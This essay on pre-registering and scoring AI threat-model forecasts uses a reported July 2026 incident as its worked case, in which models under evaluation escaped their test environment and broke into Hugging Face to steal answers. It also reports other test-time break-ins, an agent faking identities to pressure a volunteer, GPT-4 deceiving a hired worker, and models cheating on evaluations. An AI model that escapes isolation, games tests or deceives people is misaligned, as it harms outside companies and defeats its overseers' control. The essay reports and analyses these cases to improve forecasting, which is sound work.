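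*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance and reports that expects a penalty of 0.16, whereas reporting zero would raise it to 0.20. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, the same person would expect 0.32 for an honest report and 0.20 for reporting zero. Participants scored that way would do best by reporting zero for every danger they thought less likely than not.

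The Brier and log scores differ most over events that a forecaster had almost ruled out. Lowering a forecast from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent hardly changes the Brier score if the event happens, but it more than doubles the log score. A forecast of zero for something that happens has an infinite log score, which no later success can offset. This heavier penalty suits threat models, where dismissing a real danger is the most harmful mistake. Organisers who choose the log score should tell participants the lowest probability they may enter, such as 0.1 per cent, so that one careless zero doesn't decide the result.

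Log scores also translate into likelihood ratios. When the event happens, the scores of the forecasters who said 5 and 40 per cent differ by 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8, because the second forecaster gave the event eight times the probability. With several claims, the tester adds up the differences.

One event doesn't show that 5 per cent was a bad forecast, because events that deserve a 5 per cent chance still happen one time in 20. On the Brier score, a forecaster who always says 40 per cent beats one who always says 5 per cent only if such events happen more than 22.5 per cent of the time, and it takes many claims to find out whether they do.

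Most registered harms will not happen before their deadlines, so raw scores look flattering. Earthquake forecasters have the same problem. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) notes that in short-term forecasts, which give the expected number of earthquakes for each small area and period, the vast majority of observed counts are zero. Suppose a group registers 40 claims and one comes true. Someone who gave every claim 1 per cent without assessing any of them would have an average Brier score of about 0.025, which looks very good.

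The organisers should therefore compare each group's score with a simple baseline on the same claims. If a group gave 30 per cent to the claim that came true and 5 per cent to the other 39, its average is 0.015, which beats the lazy forecaster. If it gave 30 per cent to a claim that failed and 5 per cent to the rest, its average is 0.027, slightly worse than the lazy forecaster's. The organisers should choose the baseline when they lodge the form, because a weak one chosen later can make any group look good.

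### Scenarios offered only as possible

Many threat models list scenarios that could happen without giving probabilities. These scenarios have no Brier score, and scorers should not invent probabilities for them. After an incident, a supporter will read "could" as "probably would" and a critic will read it as "in theory". Assuming 50 per cent is no more neutral, because it gives every scenario a score of 0.25 whatever happens, ten times worse than the lazy forecaster's average. The participants would also be scored on a view they never expressed.

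If the event hasn't happened yet, the organisers can ask the participants for a probability now. The forecast then dates from the day they answer, even if the scenario is years older.

If nobody will give a probability, a tester can still check whether the scenario described a later incident and compare the result with the chance match rate. That measures whether the participants thought of the event, and the tester should report it separately from any forecasting score. Ranking the scenarios by likelihood gives a little more information. If participants ranked 40 scenarios and the one that came true was second, a random order would have put it in the top two only 5 per cent of the time. If it was thirtieth, they had thought of the danger but considered most of the other scenarios more likely.

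The form can let participants mark a scenario as "possible, no probability", provided that the organisers publish the number of scenarios marked this way. If 35 of 40 scenarios had no probability, readers will then know that an impressive Brier score came from five claims.

### Whether pre-registration works

Nobody seems to have tested pre-registration on threat models, but medicine and psychology have used it for long enough to provide some evidence.

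Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had its plans registered in advance, and 17 of them (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main measure. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8 per cent) showed a significant benefit on that measure.

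Registration might have caused the drop by preventing researchers from choosing their main measure after seeing the results. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Without a main measure declared in advance, their researchers could have presented one of those benefits as the headline result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Someone who searches a threat model for the scenario that fits an incident can likewise choose what to count after seeing the outcome.

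However, a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of registration from other changes between them, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. They found that the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

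Comparing studies from the same years avoids that problem but introduces others. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which journals accept or reject based on the research plan, before the results are known. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. The format prevents researchers from adjusting the hypothesis to fit the data, and it also prevents journals from rejecting a study because its hypothesis failed. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects, and researchers may also choose the format for their riskier ideas.

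van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left registered reports out. They paired 193 studies whose researchers had lodged a plan with 193 similar studies without one, and found almost no difference. On average, 69 per cent of results were positive with a plan and 68 per cent without. The studies with plans did have larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116.

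Van den Akker and colleagues found a success rate of 68 per cent for ordinary papers, while Scheel and colleagues had found 96 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Scheel and colleagues looked at each paper's first hypothesis and counted partial support as success, whereas van den Akker and colleagues included nearly every statistical test in the results. Anyone comparing the hit rates of two forecasting records should check for a similar difference in what the graders counted.

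The difference was also large for a stricter registry, which the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh runs for experiments on psychic ability. Its administrators review the plan for each confirmatory study (one that tests a stated hypothesis) and have asked for revisions to almost every submission. Researchers can't change or withdraw the plan once testing starts. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports support for 16 of 100 hypotheses in this registry, compared with 95 of 204 (47 per cent) in unregistered experiments from the same journals.

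Parapsychology is useful for this purpose because, if psychic ability doesn't exist, only about 5 per cent of sound tests should succeed by luck at the usual threshold. A rate of 47 per cent would then mostly reflect flawed experiments and selective reporting. The success rate among registered studies was still well above 5 per cent. Wiseman and Watt point out that registering a plan doesn't prevent other faults, such as clues leaking to the subjects, and that 13 of the 53 confirmatory studies were still without results or had ended early. Researchers also chose whether to register, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

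These studies suggest that registries work only if someone scrutinises the plans and nobody can hide them afterwards. That would explain why van den Akker and colleagues found no effect, but the studies differ in too many respects to prove it. The organisers of a backtesting exercise therefore have good reason to ask an outsider to try to misread each claim before they register it.

Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies in a leading psychology journal against their preregistered plans. Two studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that they did not fully disclose. These changes affected the statistical analysis in 13 studies and the rules for excluding data in 12.

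Claesen and colleagues started with 38 plans. They dropped seven that lacked basic details, such as the sample size or the analysis, and four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan.

Later checks have found similar results. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compares 459 plans with the resulting articles and reports that more than half of the studies left out a hypothesis, more than half added one, and 18 per cent reversed the direction of one. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published studies of brain waves fully followed their plans.

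Such checks can show that a paper differs from its plan, but not why, or whether the difference affected the result. Some differences are minor, such as one that researchers disclosed, testing 81 children instead of 80. A reversed hypothesis is more serious, because it is like registering an event as unlikely and later claiming to have expected it. Organisers can prevent this by publishing the original form, with every claim on it, beside the scores and having someone other than the scorers compare the two.

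### Lessons from earthquake forecasting

Seismologists have gone further than psychologists in keeping forecasters from scoring their own forecasts. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability began work in California in 2007, after decades of disputes over claimed predictions. By 2018 it had four testing centres on four continents and had tested more than 400 models and model versions, according to *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018).

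For each experiment, the participants first agree on the region, its division into small cells, the range of magnitudes, the period, the official earthquake catalogue and the scoring method. Each team then states how many earthquakes its model forecasts in every cell, leaving nothing to settle later. If a forecast changes from day to day, the team hands over the model's source code, and the testing centre runs it automatically. When earthquakes happen, the testers take them from the catalogue as they stand, and neither side may reinterpret them afterwards. Schorlemmer and colleagues list hindsight bias among the errors these rules reduce.

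A good fit to the past can be misleading, as one result shows. In an early experiment, the best model for California in 2006–2010 extrapolated from the locations of many small earthquakes. Rhoades and colleagues combined it with other models and tuned the combinations on 31 earthquakes from the same period. Five combinations fitted those earthquakes significantly better than the original model, even after a statistical penalty for their extra adjustable parameters. The best gained more than 0.5 per earthquake on a logarithmic scale, which means it gave the earthquakes that happened roughly 1.6 times the probability that the original model did.

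*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) scored 16 of these combinations on 40 earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. None did significantly better than the original model, so the large gains on past data had not carried over. Some of the 40 earthquakes happened before Rhoades and colleagues published the combinations in 2014, so the test wasn't entirely blind, but knowing about those earthquakes could only have helped the combinations. With so few earthquakes, many of them in clusters, a small real advantage might have gone unnoticed.

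Backtests of threat-modelling methods don't even have a statistical penalty for extra choices, so a good fit in one deserves less trust still.

Forecasters have done better in larger tests. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* covers 27 models that produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018, a period with 597 earthquakes of the relevant size. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95 per cent with their magnitudes. A single right-or-wrong score would have hidden these differences. Organisers of an AI exercise could likewise register separate claims about how many incidents of a given kind will happen, what they will affect and how severe they will be.

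AI incidents are harder to score than earthquakes because instruments record earthquakes automatically, while a company may not disclose an accident. Serious AI incidents are also much rarer, and even seismologists regard a lack of data as their main limitation. Still, most of the method needs no instruments. Organisers of several exercises could agree on one list of incidents and one scoring rule, and give all the forms to an outside group that runs no exercises of its own.

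### Current practice in AI

The State of AI Report makes about ten forecasts each year. Of the 69 it has graded, it counts 33 as hits. The same people write and grade the forecasts, and they print a reason for every grade so that outsiders can disagree. Forecasts that come true late still count as misses. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss in 2019 and kept that grade, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022.

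In *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the State of AI Report's graders gave a partial hit to a forecast that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, although the November elections had not yet taken place. In 2024 they also gave a partial hit to a forecast that the authorities would investigate an AI media company over misuse in that year's election, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." With a fixed scoring date after each deadline, the graders could have given both forecasts a plain yes or no.

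Wording is another weak point. The State of AI Report promises never to edit a forecast after publication, but it lists as a hit a forecast about a large AI company getting its own chip business, with a note that the 2024 slides "broadened to 'acquires or builds'". Nine forecasts are now open. An outsider could probably check the one that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its original instance shuts down. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027", and does not define AGI (artificial general intelligence).

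None of the forecasts has a probability, so a safe prediction counts as much as a bold one. The graders rightly object to comparing their record with a coin toss, because many of their forecasts were unlikely to come true. Without probabilities, though, a reader can't tell whether 33 hits is more or fewer than the graders should have expected. Partial hits also increasingly affect the result. They made up 8 of the first 59 grades and 5 of the latest 10. Those latest forecasts score 20 per cent if partial hits get no credit and 45 per cent if they get half credit.

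Graders can also try to limit their own freedom by stating what evidence would reverse their verdicts. A 2026 scorecard does this for eight of the main predictions in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read June 2024 essay on the future of AI. Two years on, it rated three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The one it rated as wrong was that open-source models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the best open models were only about three to six months behind. The grader promised to change the verdict back to "open" if the gap grew to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

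That commitment is valuable because readers can hold the grader to it. However, it dates from 2026, so it restricts only how the grader treats later evidence. The grader had already seen two years of results when deciding what the essay meant, and chose the meaning that a careful reader in 2024 would have taken from it. That standard is sensible but hard to apply for someone who knows the outcome. One reader objected that open models were still well behind and that investors clearly expected the leading companies to stay ahead. The grader conceded that the fading of open models and the lack of a lasting lead were separate claims, and that someone could consider the first wrong and the second undecided. A registration form would have separated them in 2024, and one would also have settled many of the arguments over grading AI 2027.

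### Leaving room for the unexpected

Requiring checkable claims may make it harder for an exercise to find harms that nobody has listed yet, which is its purpose. Participants who know their claims will be scored may stick to events with a clear date and number, and neglect harms that build up slowly. Psychologists have raised a similar worry about pre-registration. Van den Akker and colleagues summarise it as a fear of boring papers with no room for unexpected discoveries. Writing claims also takes time. If a group needs 20 minutes to agree on the claim for each scenario, 40 scenarios will take more than 13 hours.

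The Koestler registry deals with this by accepting two kinds of study. It holds 53 confirmatory studies and 45 exploratory ones, which have much lighter requirements, and researchers must declare at the start which kind they are doing. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, registered reports also let researchers add exploratory analyses once the results are in, though even minor changes to the plan need an editor's approval.

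An exercise can likewise separate proposing ideas from registering claims. Participants spend most of the day proposing whatever they like, with no mention of deadlines or probabilities. The organisers archive every idea and then turn perhaps ten into registered claims. To avoid choosing only the easy ones, they could take the five that participants consider most important and draw five more at random. If an incident later resembles one of the other ideas, the archive will show that somebody thought of it. The idea gets no forecasting score, but the organisers can register a claim about the next incident of that kind.

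Even with the activities separated, organisers will register dull claims if funders compare exercises by their Brier scores alone, because anyone can score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Funders could also ask how many of the archived ideas were new to the people responsible for security, and how many led them to change something.

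## A worked case: the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Six features of the break-in matter for scoring. The models belonged to the developer running them, and they were under evaluation. They left their isolated environment and harmed an outside company. They did so to do better on a test. According to Fortune (2026), the models concluded that stealing the answers was the best way to get a high score. OpenAI later revised its account of the models' goal, but the test remained the motive. Finally, the victim noticed the break-in first. Five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its own AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion.

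Matching rules should be written before the incident, but these were written after it. The six features come from the break-in itself, so they are a fair way to compare documents with one another but a poor measure of how much anyone foresaw. The choice of documents also favours apparent hits, since some are well known only because their authors claimed credit afterwards. The same two rules apply to every document, to limit the room for adjustment. Under the loose rule, a document matches if it describes an AI system getting into somebody else's computers without a person telling it to. Under the strict rule, a single passage must contain at least four of the six features.

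### Six features, five sets of documents

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two tabletop exercises, in April and June 2025, and described the April one in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). It then published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a framework for spotting early signs of trouble. The framework lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, such as deception and "unauthorized resource acquisition", and defines warning levels from 0 to 5.

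The think tank RAND ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), which RAND published on 22 October, describes the results. The other documents are four forecasting questions. Three are on the site Metaculus and are about AI systems gaining unauthorised access. The fourth is from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and is about state attacks that use AI.

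In the table, "premise" marks anything that the organisers of an exercise supplied.

| Feature | 2025 exercises | Warning framework | Robot Insurgency | Unauthorised-access questions | State-attack question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own model | Yes (premise) | Partly: any general-purpose AI | No: origin unknown | No: any AI system | No |
| Under evaluation | No | Partly: reports misbehaviour in tests | No | No | No |
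| Leaves isolation | Partly (premise): control may be lost | Yes | Partly (premise): already loose | Yes, in one of the three | No |
| Harms an outside company | No | Partly: takes outside resources | Partly (premise): attacks whole countries | Partly: enters another system | Partly: disrupts infrastructure |
| To do better on a test | No | Partly: pursues the wrong goal | No: motive unknown | No | No |
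| Victim notices first | No | No | Partly (premise): attack precedes attribution | No | No |

If only full matches count, no document has more than one of the six features. If partial matches count as half a point, the framework scores three and no other document scores above one and a half. The framework, Robot Insurgency and the Metaculus questions pass the loose rule, but no document passes the strict one.

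The framework leads mostly because it is so broad. It would cover a shopping agent that lies to a customer about a price (deception), a companion chatbot that picks out lonely users and presses them to keep paying (manipulation), and a warehouse agent that disables its off switch to finish a job (self-preservation). These three hypothetical incidents are too few to measure how often the framework matches by chance, but it is hard to invent a misbehaving AI system that it would leave out. A loose match with it is therefore very little evidence of foresight.

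The framework's closest single passage describes a test of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model needed a person to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired someone online and claimed to have a vision impairment. A model under evaluation deceived an outsider to complete its task, but it didn't break into anything, and the story was almost three years old when the framework came out.

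The framework also tends to treat misbehaviour in tests as less worrying than misbehaviour in deployed systems. Level 1 ("low") covers signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations. Reaching Level 2 requires several research findings about the same behaviour, whereas isolated incidents in deployed systems are enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also called for continuous monitoring after deployment. A developer who followed that advice exactly would have been monitoring its products in July 2026, while the danger came from its tests. The framework provides good terms for describing the break-in, but it did not predict it.

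### Premises and conclusions

In the April 2025 exercise, the organisers announced ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. They later added signs of foreign interference and hints that China had developed artificial general intelligence. Participants played American agencies and foreign governments, and discussed how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the problem and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

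The exercise thus took an AI company's loss of control of a model as a premise rather than forecasting it, so it deserves no credit for foreseeing the break-in. Its output was about the response, and the break-in barely tested Huang's conclusion because the two companies handled most of the response themselves.

The Institute for Security and Technology's account of what its exercises showed has changed over time. In May 2025, the lesson was that crisis response models "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that the two exercises had revealed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of losing control. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, says the exercises had shown that "existing monitoring and response mechanisms" lagged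 well behind what models could do. Monitoring appears only in this last version, published after OpenAI's monitoring had failed that summer. Participants may well have discussed monitoring in 2025, but only notes from the time could establish that.

RAND's exercise began with a huge cyberattack on the United States that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and didn't know at first who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Fifty people, including serving and former officials, took part across the four sessions.

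The exercise's main conclusion was that the government must be able to find out quickly who is behind an attack. The organisers had deliberately withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants to consider it, so almost any group would have put attribution near the top. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in when it disclosed the intrusion, but the match is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. The similar delays, one week in the exercise and five days between the two companies' announcements, are a coincidence, because the organisers' week was just the gap between two halves of a game.

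When discussing what they would need, participants themselves added a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or deliberate. They also expected to need help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts, and information from the owners of the affected networks. Both expectations held up well. Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's admission identified the attacker, and Fortune notes that the public knows about the break-in only because the companies volunteered the information.

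A later reader could choose whichever time window best fits the break-in. Smith and colleagues say these exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future. July 2026 falls inside that window if counted from spring 2025, when the sessions began. But their summary of this scenario sets it in "late 2025–early 2026", which would make the break-in late. Neither date was a forecast. RAND chose a near future because AI was improving quickly and it wanted to explore what a crisis could look like in the short term, and it gave no probability for the attack.

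The RAND scenario also describes a different kind of event from the break-in. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI system that misbehaves and a "rogue" one, which has escaped its servers and is evading human control. OpenAI's models misbehaved, whereas the agents in RAND's scenario had gone rogue. The exercise should not be credited with anticipating the break-in, though its participants deserve some credit for working out who would hold the evidence after an attack by AI agents.

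### What the forecasters said

The forecasting questions are the only documents here with probabilities. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) asked whether this would happen before 2025. The 29 people who answered on 9 and 10 December 2024 gave it a combined probability of 5 per cent, and it didn't happen.

An older version of the question asked about the years before 2033. Metaculus had this version at 91 per cent in about September 2024, a date inferred from the news stories displayed alongside it. By about mid-October it was at 95 per cent, according to the figure displayed beside another AI question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*. Users of the prediction market Manifold traded on a copy, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized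 access*, and put the chance at 88 per cent.

Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which opened on 9 May 2025, comes closest in wording to the break-in. It covers access to systems outside the AI's "designated environment". Its 14 forecasters gave a median date of 10 July 2028 for such access and a one-in-four chance of it by 30 January 2027, so they put the chance of it happening by July 2026 at less than 25 per cent.

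| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported access before 2025 | 5% | Did not happen | 0.0025 |
| Reported access before 2033 | 91%, then 95% | Happened, if the break-in counts | 0.0081, then 0.0025 |
| Copy of the same question | 88% | Happened, if the break-in counts | 0.0144 |
| Access outside the designated environment by July 2026 | Below 25% | Happened, if the break-in counts | Above 0.56 |
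| State attack on infrastructure before July 2026 | 4% | Did not happen | 0.0016 |

The forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent have the same Brier score (0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible). They don't contradict each other, because one covered three weeks and the other more than eight years. But someone could quote only the 5 per cent forecast to argue that forecasters dismissed the danger, or only the 95 per cent forecast to argue that they saw it coming.

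Converting the forecasts to a common date makes them easier to compare. If the chance of such an event stayed constant from week to week, 5 per cent in three weeks would amount to about 76 per cent by July 2026, and the 95 per cent forecast would imply about 47 per cent. The question from May 2025 implied less than 25 per cent. The chance was probably rising as models improved, which would push the first figure up and the second down, widening the disagreement. The questions differ a little in wording, and forecasters rarely distinguish 5 per cent from 1 per cent on a question that closes the next day. Still, anyone who cites one of these numbers as "what forecasters thought" is choosing from a wide range.

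The poor score for the May 2025 question needs careful interpretation because it treats a forecast about a date as a yes-or-no forecast for July 2026, a month that matters only because of the break-in. A fairer description is that the event came in the earliest quarter of the forecasters' range. That should happen to good forecasters one time in four, so it is only weak evidence that these forecasters predicted too late a date. The 88 per cent and May 2025 forecasts also lack exact dates, so their scores are provisional.

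The break-in may not have been the first event of its kind. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's August post, Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, in one case as early as April. Anthropic disclosed this only at the end of July. A question about when an AI first gained unauthorised access would therefore have an earlier answer than one about when somebody first reported it.

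The question about state attacks got the best score in the table, but it has no bearing on the break-in, which fell outside both its scope and its dates. Its background section mentions a 2025 spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI for most of the work. Its writers had that danger in mind, not a model acting for itself.

On these figures, the forecasters who answered the long-range question did best. They correctly expected this general kind of event, although a deadline eight years away made it an easy forecast. Those who estimated when it would happen expected it to happen later than it did.

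### Claims made afterwards

The earliest claim that someone had foreseen the break-in came before anybody knew whose agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion "matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". At the time, it suspected that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open model. Five days later it emerged that no human attacker had been involved, and commentators began to match the break-in to warnings about AI escaping its developers' control. Hugging Face's claim was right about the method, since autonomous agents did carry out a long attack at machine speed, but wrong about who was behind them. Because the break-in could fit two such different scenarios within a week, it is a poor test of either.

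**"What we knew would happen."** In its August post, the Institute for Security and Technology assigned the Hugging Face break-in, the Anthropic cases, and a case from tests by the UK AI Security Institute to Level 2 of its framework. In the UK case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer refused. At least four levels are defensible under the February rules.

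| Level | Rule in February 2026 | Why the incidents could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations | All the models were under test |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings about the same behaviour | There were few incidents, and all involved unauthorised access |
| 3 | Two or more of the seven behaviours in the same system | The post identifies two in the Hugging Face case |
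| 4 | Three or more of the behaviours in a single case | The post identifies three in the British case |

Level 4 also lists widespread incidents and measurable harm, and it isn't clear whether every condition must hold. But the post changes the February rules. Incidents now reach Level 2 when they move from testing to production *and* several signs point to the same behaviour, whereas in February either was enough. "Production" used to mean AI products in use, and now means the live systems of the companies that the models attacked. There is no reason to suspect exaggeration, because the new reading produces a lower level than some of the alternatives, but the matching rule was still rewritten after the event.

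The post's title is a bigger problem. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues called loss of control "hypothetical", gave no probability for it, and took no position on the current warning level. Their argument that all seven behaviours had already appeared somewhere supports "we warned that this could happen" but not "we knew". The title's claim holds if it means only that AI systems sometimes take access that nobody gave them. Anyone who reads more into it risks misremembering how confident the group was and treating a match with a very broad list as an achievement. The post's opening also lists scheming among the behaviours involved, but none of its three case analyses connects scheming to an incident.

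Epoch AI claimed that measurements and expert assessments had given reason to expect models to be capable of such an attack. This is a narrower claim than saying we should have seen the attack coming, and the evidence for it is good. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task that would have taken human experts several working days. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol had discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

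However, these were measurements of the newest models, including one of the two that broke in. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos score far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's own index of hacking skill, so someone extrapolating from that trend in 2025 would have expected this level of skill later. The claim holds for a reader in early July 2026 but is much weaker for one a year earlier.

Epoch AI also separates what the models could do from what they chose to do, and claims only that their capability was unsurprising. It does mention one case relevant to their choice, in which a model that testers had accidentally given an impossible challenge tried to get into the testing system itself. That case shares more features with the break-in than anything in the table does, but Epoch AI picked it out after the event, and a fair test would also count the impossible challenges that models gave up on. Epoch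 AI's claim is the best supported of those made afterwards, because it is about capability and uses scores that anyone can check, and because Epoch AI admits that the details were hard to predict.

After the break-in, a veteran of the debate over AI risk asked Claude how prescient four early sources had been: Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI as a global risk, Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation in which the veteran had taken part. Claude judged that Yudkowsky's paper and Bostrom's book were mostly right about what the problem would look like but mostly wrong about what the technology would look like. It said researchers had since observed some of the drives Omohundro described, though in systems unlike those he expected.

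These verdicts are modest, and Claude was sensibly asked to look for false or overconfident claims as well as accurate ones, and to check its own findings. But it judged the documents using what people knew in summer 2026, with no rule for what counted as a match and no decoys. The person who chose the documents had a stake in one of them and had not vetted the results. All four documents came from people worried about AI, so a reader can't tell whether sceptics writing in the same years did any worse. The conclusion is plausible when stated as broadly as "capable systems may pursue goals in ways their makers didn't intend". But the exercise, which its author presented as only informal, is weak evidence of foresight.

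A fairer version would add passages by sceptics from the same years, then use a model whose training data doesn't mention the break-in to match all the passages against real and decoy incidents.

### A prediction from before the event

In an online discussion after the break-in, a commenter challenged others to produce an advance prediction and could name only one, an essay by Seth Herd from about late 2025. The essay imagines a near future in which companies deploy useful but often foolish AI agents whose blunders alarm the public. In that future, "alarming, apparently misaligned goals like hacking, stealing, and manipulation are sometimes chosen". Herd adds that these would be sensible ways to do what users asked if the agents were competent enough to get away with it.

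Herd's essay barely passes the loose rule. It comes close to the motive because its agents break rules to complete the tasks people gave them, which is more specific than "AI might go rogue". But the agents are products in use rather than models under test, and they fail through incompetence, whereas OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face because they were very good at hacking. The essay gives no probability or deadline for a hack, and its main subject is how the public would react. Herd expected the scenario to be wrong in many ways and offered it as an aid to thinking.

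It was therefore a dated description, not a registered forecast, and it deserves some credit for the motive but none for the setting. Someone in the same discussion thought the event had been easy to predict, citing a model that had escaped a test environment in April and the high rate of cheating that METR had measured in GPT-5.6 Sol. When challenged, this person admitted they had not registered a prediction and agreed that it was "easy to say in retrospect".

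### The case that the general warning was right

The best argument for the people who gave the general warning is that they explained why such a thing would happen, and others had rejected their explanation. Astral Codex Ten makes this argument. In an old thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. For about five years, critics had argued that language models made this story obsolete because they had no goals. The critics said these models only predicted the next word and would behave well if asked to imitate a well-behaved assistant.

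AI 2027, the scenario published in April 2025, replied that this was temporary. Companies wanted agents, so they would train models on tasks such as coding and hacking and reward them for success. Models trained this way would come to pursue success itself, even by means their makers hadn't intended. Fifteen months later, models under test attacked another company to do well on a task. Nobody had told them to, or bribed or tricked them into it.

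Sources from before the break-in also show that people disputed the danger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI policy circles often saw loss of control as speculative and closer to science fiction. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in July 2025 likened it to a "sci-fi movie" and said it worried him less than misuse, though he called it a grave concern. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that after the break-in Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused training. Alexander found this reaction baffling because he thought anyone who had read the literature should have expected such an event.

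How much credit the warning deserves depends on whom it is compared with. In autumn 2024, Metaculus forecasters already thought it 95 per cent likely that an AI would break into another system by 2033. Even someone who had been certain of it would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 against them, so the bare claim that it would happen someday deserves almost no credit by that comparison. The claim could deserve a lot of credit compared with the views of critics who thought that language models could not pursue goals at all, but those critics gave no probabilities. The timing was less certain. Someone who had been certain in May 2025 that such a break-in would happen by July 2026 would have a ratio of more than 4 against the forecast on that month's Metaculus question, but nobody seems to have recorded such a prediction.

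Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral source on its critics. A careful tester would look for what the critics themselves said before July 2026. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes people who dismissed the break-in as a marketing stunt or insisted that software has no intentions, but statements made in late July are poor evidence of what informed sceptics expected in June.

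Being right about the attack also doesn't confirm every related belief. Some people concluded from the break-in that current methods of making AI well-behaved don't work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that this did not follow, because OpenAI might not have applied those methods to some of the models involved. He warned that people worried about AI would look foolish if they overclaimed. AI 2027's account of why agents would pursue success in unintended ways still deserves credit, more than any of the exercises or the warning framework, because it described a mechanism that fits the break-in and that serious people had rejected.

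### The case that the details were missed

None of the documents in the table describes an attack on somebody else that starts from a company's own safety test. People had generally assumed that tests would show a developer that a model was dangerous before it could hurt anyone. Some wrote that assumption into their rules. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* counts only a deployed system "used in the real world, not just a lab demo". Under a strict reading, models that escaped from a test and broke into a real company would not qualify, however much harm they did.

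The motive was also stranger than any that had been described. Astral Codex Ten quotes David Spies, who examined ExploitGym after the break-in and argued that it was badly designed. Its tasks had several possible solutions, but only the one its designers intended earned credit, and the model was not told which one that was. A model that found two solutions could guess or look for the answer key. Many threat models covered AI systems that seek power or resist being shut down. A model that breaks into a company because a test is ambiguous is a different danger, which a developer could reduce by fixing the test.

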